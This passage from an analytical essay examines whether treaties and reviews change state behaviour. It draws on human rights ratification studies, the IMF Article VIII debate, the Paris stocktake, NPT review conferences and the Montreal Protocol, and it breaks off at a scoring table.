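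Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better ratings, but often only slightly. Among countries with the worst genocide ratings, 47 percent had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50 percent of those with no recorded genocide. If a country is equally likely to belong to either group, learning that it has ratified raises the chance that it has no recorded genocide from 50 to about 52 percent. In an article for general readers, Hathaway named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey as countries that had ratified the torture convention despite documented abuses.

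To test whether the treaties themselves had an effect, Hathaway used regressions that controlled for factors including war, population, wealth, economic growth, aid, democracy and the previous year's rating. She also counted the years since ratification, in case treaties took time to work. The table shows how ratifiers compared with what these factors would predict. "Full democracies" are countries with the top score on a ten-point scale, except in the genocide row, which includes scores from 8 to 10.

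| Treaty | Practice | All countries | Full democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide | Worse | Better |
| Torture Convention | Torture | No significant difference | Worse |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Fair trials and civil liberties | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Optional Protocol to the covenant | Civil liberties | No significant difference | Better |
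| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Women in parliament | No significant difference | Better |

The two "worse" results are fragile. The one for genocide disappeared when Hathaway removed the controls for individual countries, while the torture result for all countries became significant only when she removed them. Of the favorable results for democracies, only the one for genocide held up when she included every country with a democracy score of 6 or more. She found no treaty whose ratification reliably went with better practice across all countries.

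Hathaway's explanation, which is close to the signalling model, is that where monitoring is weak, governments get credit for the position they take, whatever they do afterwards. Ratifying may even relieve pressure for more demanding reforms. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, object that if ratifying had no downside, every government would do it, and many do not. Governments may also get less credit than this explanation suggests, since researchers who looked for extra aid, economic agreements or public praise after governments ratified four human rights treaties found almost none.

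Both objections are reasonable, but signing can have consequences and still reveal little about commitment. This happens if it burdens sincere governments about as much as insincere ones. It may burden sincere governments more, because a government with independent courts has to take what it ratifies seriously, while a dictator who controls the judges does not. This might be why Hathaway found that full democracies with the best ratings often ratified less than those with slightly worse ratings.

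Her results also depend on how monitors counted abuses, which has changed over time. Monitors have become better at finding abuse and hold governments to a stricter standard. Suppose police torture 100 people in 1985 and monitors record 20 cases, then in 2005 police torture 50 people and monitors record 30. Recorded cases have risen by half even though torture has halved. Since more countries ratify treaties as time passes, stricter monitoring can make ratification look harmful.

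Fariss built a dataset that corrects for these changes in the reports. Hathaway had included a time trend, which would remove a steady drift in standards but not an uneven one. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss found that ratifiers respect human rights more than other countries, and the result held across several measures and model specifications. His correction is a good reason to doubt that ratification worsens human rights, but it leaves open whether the treaties improved behaviour or better-behaved governments ratified them.

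### Do treaties constrain or screen?

A treaty constrains its members if it changes what they do, and screens them if it attracts those that would have behaved well anyway. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms. The most detailed dispute about these mechanisms concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

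Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data on Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But much of the change came before signing. Around four years beforehand, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF had pressed countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

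Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, for the decision to sign, restrictions among signatories, and restrictions among non-signatories. This let her account for unmeasured factors, such as a government's commitment to open markets, that might affect both signing and later behaviour. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing lowered the chance of new ones by 13 percentage points. After that the effect almost vanished. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because the effort of qualifying keeps out governments that would not comply.

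Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government may improve its policies before signing because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused the improvement. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, pointing out that countries restricted payments more in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which is odd for governments worried about their reputations. Long before joining, signatories had also behaved differently from countries that never signed.

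The statistical part of the reply is stronger. One variable in von Stein's model almost perfectly identified countries that had already signed, which makes this type of estimate unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model without the correction for unmeasured factors. The estimated first-year effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so most of the gap between her results and the original ones came from other modelling choices, especially how each side handled time.

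They then matched countries that signed with similar countries that did not, using earlier restrictions and signs of political will such as membership of the world trade system. Of 66 signatories, between 42 and 47 had a suitable match. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and by 24.2 points the year after. The same-year figure is hard to interpret because the IMF generally did not let countries sign while they still had restrictions. The figure for the year after has a 95 percent interval from 3.9 to 43.1, so the effect could be large or quite small. Matching also can't rule out unmeasured differences between the countries.

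Both sides agree that an Article VIII signature is informative, because countries had to do something difficult in order to sign. That makes it like the climate club with an entry requirement, while most human rights treaties are like the club without one. But a signature that only screens for governments that were going to behave well anyway does not make an agreement a genuine commitment.

### Pledges that restate existing plans

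Governments can also promise what they already intend to do. The European Union's Kyoto target was an 8 percent cut from 1990 levels. When its members divided up the target, Germany took on a cut of 21 percent and Britain 12.5 percent, while Spain could raise its emissions by 15 percent. Together, the German and British cuts were slightly larger than the reduction the whole Union had to make. Much of the German cut came from the collapse of East German industry, and much of the British cut came from a switch from coal to gas that was already under way. Gardiner concludes that the Union was always likely to meet its target. Critics have asked whether the Montreal Protocol also wrote existing plans into law.

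He makes a similar charge about the Paris Agreement with less evidence. He reports speculation that many national pledges do not depart from business as usual, a claim he takes from a review article that cites another author for it. His own figures fit the claim poorly, since analysts before Paris expected 4 to 5°C of warming under business as usual, against at most 3.6°C under the first pledges. The claim could still be true of many countries, because "business as usual" in such projections may leave out policies that governments have already adopted. It is well supported for a few, such as Turkey and Russia, whose targets were weaker than their existing trends.

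Gardiner also suggests that China may have promised a peak by 2030 because its emissions had already peaked by 2014. They did level off around then but later rose again, so the promise was less empty than it looked. A fairer test is to compare a pledge with forecasts that independent analysts published before the government made it, though those forecasts may be wrong.

Promising to carry out an existing plan can be useful. If breaking the promise would bring a heavy penalty, it protects the plan from a successor who wants to drop it, while the government that made the plan gives up very little. Here *s* is low and *i* is high. The Paris pledges carry no such penalty. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, attribute the near-universal membership to the reputational gain from joining, the official recognition of pledges that nobody could enforce, and the damage that opposing the agreement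 would have done to most countries' reputations. They add that this explains only why countries joined, since meeting the pledges and raising them later would cost money. They warned that poor countries might pretend to fight climate change while rich countries pretended to pay them for it.

### How a cheap promise can gain force

Keohane and Oppenheimer did not think this outcome was inevitable. They expected the agreement's impact to depend on whether domestic groups that favour climate action could use it as leverage. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) make a similar case about human rights treaties in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*. They argue that governments often ratify these treaties as window dressing, which sometimes makes their practices worse, but that the growing legitimacy of human rights also helps civil society groups improve what governments do.

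Courts have given some climate promises this kind of force. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The campaign group Urgenda had brought the case under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges based the size of the cut partly on a range for rich countries that governments had acknowledged at climate conferences but had not bound themselves to meet. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about a quarter below the 1990 level, though the pandemic helped.

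In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030 and so threatened the future freedom of younger people. The court judged the law against the Paris temperature goal, which parliament had written into it. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 percent cut and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

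These successes are not typical. In February 2020 an English appeal court blocked the government's policy for a third runway at Heathrow because ministers had ignored the Paris Agreement, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision that December. Voters have been inconsistent too. In 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a law meant to deliver the country's Paris target for 2030. Two years later, 59 percent voted to make net zero by 2050 a legal requirement.

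Activists have occasionally pressed governments to keep their pledges without the help of courts or free elections. The Soviet Union signed the non-binding Helsinki Final Act in 1975 mainly to gain acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, and agreed to its human rights clauses in return. The next year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to monitor compliance with those clauses, and Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia also appealed to them. The authorities imprisoned many of these activists, and historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989.

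The Soviet leaders did not expect these consequences, so their signature was no evidence that they meant to respect human rights. A promise signals commitment only if the signer can foresee the trouble that breaking it would cause. Since the Dutch and German rulings, governments with independent courts have had good reason to expect such trouble, so a climate pledge from one of them is now better evidence of its intentions than the same pledge from a government that can dismiss its judges.

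## When does a review change what the parties do?

A weak promise matters less if the parties later have to strengthen it. Most defenders of the Paris Agreement expected regular reviews to expose the shortfall in the first pledges and push each new round higher. Many reviews produce only a document. A binding review is a periodic assessment whose result changes what a party must do or has a consequence for it.

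### The five parts of a review

Suppose ten factories on a river agree to limit their waste. Every year an inspector samples the outflow from each factory, compares the sample with the factory's limit and decides whether the factory has passed. A factory that fails must close until it has fixed the problem. This review is binding, but changing any one of its five parts could stop it from affecting what the factories do.

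- Whom the review assesses: if the inspector samples only the river, each factory can blame the other nine.
- Who supplies the evidence: if the factories send in their own samples, the dirtiest one has the most reason to send clean water.
- What standard applies: without a limit, the inspector can report how much waste a factory released but not that it released too much.
- Who decides: if all ten factories must approve the verdict, the offender can veto it.
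- What follows from a bad result: if the offender only gets a letter, it can carry on as before.

Something outside the review can sometimes make up for a part that the review lacks. For example, a letter may be enough if newspapers print it and customers stop buying. But anyone who relies on such a substitute should be able to name it.

### The Paris stocktake and compliance committee

The Paris Agreement has three review processes. Experts check each country's reports under Article 13, governments hold a global stocktake every five years under Article 14, and Article 15 sets up a compliance committee.

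| Part | Expert review (Article 13) | Global stocktake (Article 14) | Compliance committee (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it assesses | Each country | All countries together | Each country |
| Evidence | The country's own reports, which experts check | National reports, climate science and other submissions | Mainly whether a country has filed what it must |
| Standard | The country's own pledge | The agreement's long-term goals | Procedural duties, such as submitting a pledge |
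| Who decides | Expert teams | All governments, by consensus | Twelve elected experts |
| What follows from a bad result | Suggestions for improvement | Governments take the result into account in their next pledges | Advice, help or a published finding |

None of the three processes compares an individual country's pledge with the global goal, and none can penalise anyone. The stocktake applies a demanding standard, the temperature goals, but not to individual countries. The expert teams examine individual countries but are not allowed to judge whether a pledge is adequate. The committee can name a country that submits no pledge, but not one that submits a weak pledge on time.

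The requirement to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" applies only to the committee, so Gardiner goes too far in arguing that it appears to rule out shaming as well. Other governments, journalists and campaigners can still criticise whomever they like and can use the Article 13 reports as material, but they have to judge the parties' performance themselves.

The first stocktake ended at the Dubai climate conference in December 2023. In the closing document, governments credited the Paris Agreement with driving "near-universal climate action" and accepted that countries are collectively falling short. They called on one another to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels", each in its own way, and repeated a request to strengthen 2030 targets.

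The next pledges, due in February 2025, were the first chance to see whether the review had any effect. Carbon Brief reported that 95 percent of countries missed the deadline. Of the new plans that governments had submitted by the end of September, only a third expressed support for transitioning away from fossil fuels. Thirteen countries, which together produce less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets. That November, TRT World's *World headed for 2.6°C warming as countries miss climate goals* (2025) quoted Climate Action Tracker as saying that the 2035 pledges so far "don't change the dial" on 1.5°C.

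Many more pledges arrived over the following year, but together they still fall far short of UNEP's new benchmark. They might have been even weaker without the stocktake, though nobody can observe what would have happened. But governments almost completely ignored its most specific request and faced no penalty.

### A laboratory test of pledge and review

A review without penalties might still change what people do if they dislike being judged badly by their peers. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and €19 that they could lose but not contribute.

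Every chip a player contributed earned each group member five cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, everyone lost €20, which stood for a climate catastrophe. Each chip above 50 lowered the chance of this loss by two percentage points, so it fell to zero if the group contributed everything.

Above the threshold, a red chip cost its owner €1 and gave each player an expected 45 cents, made up of five cents directly and two percent of €20. The group gained a net €1.25, but the contributor lost 55 cents. Each player took home €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

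The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then announced a non-binding pledge and made contributions in two rounds. Everyone could see all the figures. One set of groups played without a review. In the other three treatments, the players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payout.

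Reviews had a clearer effect on players' proposals and pledges than on their contributions. Players proposed a target of about 79 chips without a review, and about 13 more when they expected one after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose in all three review treatments, though some of the differences were only weakly significant. Contributions did not rise significantly in any treatment. The largest increase, 19 percent, came with the review at the end. The average chance of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent with that review, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time.

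Each treatment had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A fall from 84 to 62 percent would be valuable if it were real, though catastrophe would still be more likely than not. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews did harm, and recommend keeping them and combining them with other measures.

When players graded each other before contributing, a higher pledge earned a better grade. When they graded at the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had pledged less and contributed the same amount, because everyone could see the broken promise. A review held when governments announce their pledges may therefore reward exaggeration. Players also graded themselves more leniently than others did. In the final review, they gave themselves an average grade of 2.4 but received 3.6 from the others.

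Students who meet once in a laboratory have less to fear from a bad grade in a review than governments that will deal with each other for decades. But the students also had perfect information about contributions and stated every pledge in the same unit, advantages that governments lack. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### What naming and shaming can do

Governments also answer to voters, who were not part of the laboratory work. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports four survey experiments in the United States on whether foreign criticism changes what voters think. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. The researchers randomly varied what the government then did and whether many countries said the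 United States should be ashamed of itself.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, approval was only nine points higher for a government that fully kept its promise than for one that delivered a fifth of it. When other countries criticised only the broken promise, the gap rose to about 30 points. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries. It lowered approval of the 5 percent cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

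Shaming therefore worked best against a government that did a little and hoped to get credit for it, much as the makers of a shadow solution do. It had almost no effect on a government that did nothing, because few people approved of its inaction even before the shaming.

A criticised government could also easily limit the damage. When it apologised and said it would do more in future, the loss of approval for the 5 percent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries not to meddle helped much less, reducing the loss only to 16 points. Tingley and Tomz do not know how long voters would keep accepting apologies.

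Under the Paris Agreement, a government might also avoid criticism by promising less. Tingley and Tomz did not test this, because they kept the pledge at 25 percent throughout. They also told respondents about the criticism, which many real voters would never hear about. The results are good evidence that shaming can change opinion but weaker evidence that it changes policy.

### Eleven reviews of the nuclear treaty

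The Paris stocktake has happened only once, whereas members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have met every five years or so since it took effect in 1970 to review how it is working. Most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI obliges all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

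According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 agreed on a final declaration, and those of 1980, 1990, 1995, 2005 and 2015 did not. The conferences of 2022 and 2026 also failed to agree, so seven of the eleven ended without a declaration. Disputes over whether the nuclear powers had done enough under Article VI were a central cause, but not the only one. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying.

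Even the NPT review conferences that reached agreement were only partly successful. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* finds that only the 2000 conference agreed without reservations on both a review of the previous five years and steps for the future. That conference adopted 13 practical steps towards disarmament, against which later conferences could measure progress. By 2005 several nuclear powers had disavowed them. The 2010 conference reaffirmed the steps in a 64-point plan, but left its review of the past to the conference president because the members could not agree on one.

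The most recent conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a declaration. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. The nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the deletions, including criticism of arsenal expansion and references to no first use and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

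The conference would have demanded little even if it had succeeded. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" and for a discussion of the nuclear powers' own reports at the next conference, in 2031. After the 2022 conference failed, LCNP (2022), a pro-disarmament lawyers' group, likewise judged that very little of a concrete programme had been lost. The review isn't binding if success and failure have nearly the same consequences.

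All five parts are weak here. The conferences usually discuss the nuclear powers as a group and rely heavily on their own reports about themselves. Article VI contains no number or date. The nuclear powers can veto any finding against them, and a finding would carry no penalty.

The same treaty has a much stronger review for non-nuclear states. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each state's declared nuclear material against a detailed agreement. The agency's board can find a state in breach by majority vote and report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and by the end of that year the Council had ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and imposed sanctions. Negotiators therefore knew how to design a review with consequences, but did not apply one to the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

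The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the cuts do not correspond to the review conferences' successes and failures. The largest cuts came soon after the failed conference of 1990, as the Cold War ended. The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, the month before that year's successful conference began.

The 1995 conference probably had the most influence, although the treaty's members could not agree on a review of the past. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and the nuclear powers badly wanted to make it permanent, which gave the other members something to bargain with. In return for the extension, they obtained a resolution on the Middle East, a stronger review process and a 1996 deadline for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators had been working on the test ban for over a year and finished it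 in 1996, but it has not entered into force. After the extension made the original treaty permanent, the other members could no longer use its expiry as leverage.

### The case for slow reviews

Defenders of reviews argue that they work without penalties. Regular reporting builds up data and trains officials to collect it, which gives domestic groups evidence to use against their own government. Since the end of 2024, for example, most parties to the Paris Agreement have had to report on their emissions and progress every two years in a common format. Many developing countries used to report only occasionally.

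The best evidence for this defence concerns domestic pressure. The Dutch and German climate rulings show that courts can turn an international goal into a national duty. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) describes earlier survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls if their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its commitments were voluntary. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* reports on a survey of climate policy experts, who thought shaming could help enforce many countries' pledges. They expected it to work best in countries with strong political institutions and a public that already cares about the climate.

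That last finding also limits the defence, because those countries probably need the pressure least. Of these examples, only the court rulings show a government having to do more, and the judges relied on national law and human rights as well as climate agreements. None of the examples shows that the review itself caused the change.

Slow progress should still be visible from one review to the next. More parties should report, outsiders should check more of the evidence, and the standard should become more exact. The Paris Agreement has made progress on reporting. The NPT's disarmament standard became more exact in 2000 and 2010, but in 2026 the nuclear powers were deleting specific commitments from the draft. After 56 years, the argument that progress takes time is a weak defence of the NPT review.

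### Has a review ever cost anyone anything?

A simple test is to look for a case in which reviewers found a party falling short and see what happened to that party. The review passes if the finding changed the party's obligations or made the party lose something it wanted to keep.

Some reviews lead to penalties or tighter rules. The IAEA's inspection findings on Iran led to UN sanctions. Kyoto's compliance committee suspended Greece from emissions trading over its emissions accounting, but Canada left the protocol before the committee could penalize it for its emissions. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments have used expert assessments to vote for tighter controls. The Paris stocktake and the NPT's disarmament reviews have documented serious shortfalls, but neither has led to penalties or tighter rules.

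The penalty has to result from the review. American voters may punish a president for high energy prices in the same year as a stocktake, but that isn't evidence of the stocktake's effect. The direction of the change also matters, because governments can respond to a bad review by weakening the target. If reviewers have never found a shortfall, the test is inconclusive, because the parties may have complied to avoid the penalty.

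New instruments, including most arrangements for outside review of AI developers, have little history to examine, so they have to be judged by their text. The text should specify who can declare that a named party has failed, whether that party can block the finding, and what the party must do next. If it covers all three, the first bad result will show whether the parties meant what they agreed to.

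## How does the Montreal Protocol score, and did its design cause its success?

The five indicators are based on agreements that critics found disappointing, so they need to be tested on one that worked. The usual example is the ozone regime, which consists of the 1985 Vienna Convention, the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later changes to the protocol. The regime changed so quickly that a reader can score it at three dates and see whether the warning signs diminish as the rules improve.

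The regime controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and by the 1980s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Common CFCs last 75 to 110 years in the air, as Gallagher (1992) notes in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*. As with climate change, the people who released CFCs therefore left part of the damage to later generations.

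### The 1985 Vienna Convention

By 1985, governments had been negotiating for four years. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 and wanted other countries to control uses too, starting with aerosols. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. Neither side gave way, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), so they settled for a convention on research and cooperation.

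The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment. They must control an activity only if it is found to be harmful, and only as far as their means and capabilities allow. The convention sets no limit on any chemical and no deadline for agreeing on one.

The convention shows warning signs on all five indicators. It leaves every real burden to later protocols, so the burden share is zero divided by zero and cannot be calculated. Its main duty is vague. Governments report on their own measures, nobody checks the reports, and the text sets no penalty for doing nothing. Joining committed a government to little beyond research and exchanging information, which an insincere one could easily accept. The parties were to meet regularly and review the science, but a new protocol would bind a government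 only if it chose to join that protocol.

Someone scoring the convention in 1985 would therefore have called it a probable shadow solution, and the Montreal Protocol would have proved them wrong two years later. The best evidence against that verdict was a separate resolution that negotiators adopted the same day as the convention, which set up talks on a CFC protocol and aimed to conclude them at a conference in 1987. In May 1985, two months after the signing, British scientists reported that a "hole" in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica each spring. Public concern grew quickly, which unexpectedly helped the plan.

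### The 1987 Protocol

The protocol controlled five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used to put out fires. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) contains the original text, whose main provision is a schedule of limits on CFCs for each party:

- from July 1989, no more than the party's 1986 level
- from July 1993, no more than 80 percent of that level
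- from July 1998, no more than 50 percent.

Halons were subject only to a freeze at 1986 levels, starting in 1992.

#### Precision

The protocol defines what it limits precisely enough for two accountants to get the same answer. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, and the protocol weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys:

consumption = Σ (productionᵢ + importsᵢ − exportsᵢ) × dᵢ

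Here *dᵢ* is the ozone-depleting potential of chemical *i*, which is 1.0 for CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 would start from 1,400 weighted tonnes. To get down to 80 percent, it would have to cut 280 weighted tonnes, which it could do by giving up 280 tonnes of CFC-12 or 350 tonnes of CFC-113. Each country could therefore start with whichever uses were cheapest to replace.

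The protocol limits both production and consumption. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated this article, explains why in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40 percent of what they produced, so they could have met the limit by cutting exports, leaving their foreign customers with shortages but avoiding any at home. Reinstein and a European negotiator agreed over dinner that limiting both was the only solution. Neither had the authority to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so.

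#### Timing

The schedule was slightly backloaded. Equal yearly steps from September 1987 would have produced a cut of about 27 percent by July 1993, but the protocol required 20 percent by then and no cut before. By that date Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and Canada's Brian Mulroney had left office, though Helmut Kohl and François Mitterrand had not. The parties could also cancel the final step to 50 percent by a two-thirds vote, if that majority accounted for two-thirds of the parties' total consumption. But the freeze took effect within two years and restricted a market that industry expected to grow.

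Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years, and could increase their use up to that level in the meantime. China and India had not yet joined, but they had about 1.9 billion people between them. At 0.3 kilograms per person, the 1987 terms would have allowed them to increase their use to some 570,000 tonnes a year, around half of what the whole world used in 1986.

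#### Enforcement and the trade ban

To check compliance, the protocol relied on governments' own yearly figures for production, imports and exports. Article 8, on non-compliance, only required the parties to approve a procedure at their first meeting. The United States had proposed a detailed procedure late in the talks, and some Europeans suspected the Americans of trying to clutter the agenda, as Victor (1996) recounts in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*.

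The protocol was much tougher on countries that stayed out. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Within three years they were to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing those from non-members too, unless they objected to the list. Within five years they were to consider restricting imports of goods made using the chemicals, such as electronics. From 1993, any controlled chemicals a member exported to a non-member counted towards its own consumption. A non-member could avoid the bans only by showing that it was obeying the same limits.

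Reinstein says the ban was a message to countries such as South Korea that they would gain nothing by staying out. Suppose, for example, that an exporting country saves 4 points by continuing to use CFCs and earns 10 from selling refrigerators abroad. If a share *s* of its customers live in member countries, it loses 10*s* points by staying out, so joining is better once *s* exceeds 0.4. The protocol could not enter into force until countries with two-thirds of 1986 consumption had ratified it, so the group behind the ban was bound to be large from the start.

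The threat was also credible, because members had a selfish reason to carry it out. Without a ban, foreign firms using cheap CFCs could undercut refrigerator makers that had switched to more expensive substitutes. The ban also made leaving less attractive, since a country that withdrew would face the same restrictions as other outsiders, but it did not directly punish members that cheated.

#### Costs and review

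Joining in 1987 signalled different things for different governments. American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and equipment worth more than $128 billion relied on them, so the US government was accepting limits that American industry called expensive. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let it count certain unfinished factories towards its 1986 level. Developing countries promised little for the first ten years.

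The protocol's most unusual feature was its review. Expert panels had to assess the science, technology and economics in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The parties could then use the findings to tighten the limits on the listed chemicals. If they could not reach consensus, they could adopt new limits by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption. Six months after official notice, the new limits would bind every party, including those that had voted against them. The review counts as binding by the standard used for Paris and the nuclear treaty, although in 1987 nobody knew whether governments would use it.

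The 1987 text would score well on precision and review, but its scores on the other criteria would be in doubt. Informed observers also had doubts. Gallagher wrote that by June 1990 the protocol had failed in its central aim of halting ozone loss and repairing the damage. That was true but slightly unfair, because the protocol had been in force for only 18 months, and CFCs last so long that even an immediate worldwide ban could not have repaired the ozone layer by then.

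### The changes of 1990 and 1992

The parties used the review to rewrite the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) contains the London adjustments, and an amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives the dates agreed in Copenhagen. The table shows how much CFC rich countries could still consume at the end of each year, as a share of their 1986 consumption.

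| Year | 1987 schedule | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1998 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London revision dropped the cut planned for 1993, so its limits were looser than the original ones for two years. But over the full period from 1993 to 2000, it lowered total allowed consumption from 5.75 to 3.45 times the 1986 annual level. The Copenhagen revision lowered the total to 1.5 times that level, about a quarter of what the 1987 schedule allowed, apart from small exemptions for essential uses.

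These "adjustments" needed no new ratification. Adding new chemicals or institutions required an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London amendment took just over two years to enter into force and the Copenhagen amendment about a year and a half, so the voting rule saved time for chemicals already on the list. The OECD notes that the parties have always made adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have persuaded reluctant governments to agree, but we cannot tell from the record how often.

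Copenhagen also set a schedule for phasing out HCFCs, which are less harmful substitutes for CFCs, from 1996 to 2030. Most of the cuts came early. The schedule required a 35 percent cut by 2004 and a 65 percent cut by 2010, while equal annual cuts would have required 24 percent and 41 percent. A distant end date alone is therefore poor evidence of backloading, and the reader also needs to check the steps before it.

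#### The Multilateral Fund

The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the agreed extra costs developing countries face in switching away from the controlled chemicals. Contributions follow the scale the UN uses for its own budget and must come on top of other aid. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most rich ones, so neither group can control the money alone.

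Donors and developing countries both have obligations. The amended protocol says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on whether the money and technology arrive. If a country cannot comply because this support did not arrive, it can notify the other parties, and nobody can open non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met and decided what to do. Most climate finance, unlike the Fund, gives poor countries no comparable remedy if donors fall short.

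China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had said before London that they would not join without financial help, so their decisions are good evidence that the Fund mattered. The trade restrictions were also taking effect in those years, and the Fund and the restrictions probably reinforced each other.

#### The non-compliance procedure

In 1992 the parties adopted the procedure they had put off in Montreal. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, another party, the secretariat or the offending party itself can raise a problem. A committee of ten elected parties then looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations, but a party involved in the case may not help write them. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The full meeting of the parties decides what to do. *Annex V* lists the options as assistance, cautions, and suspension of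 rights under the protocol, including rights to trade and to money from the Fund.

Early on, the committee mostly tried to obtain missing data. Victor counts 16 cases up to 1995 in which the committee summoned parties that had persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. When the parties threatened to cut off Mauritania's money from the Fund, the country responded almost at once. The committee paid little attention to whether the reported figures were accurate.

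Victor also found that the protocol's strict limits had made some parties wary of a stronger procedure because they were unsure they could comply. Deeper agreements may need stronger enforcement, as Downs and colleagues claim, but deeper commitments also give governments a reason to resist it.

### The scores at three dates

| Indicator | Vienna, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
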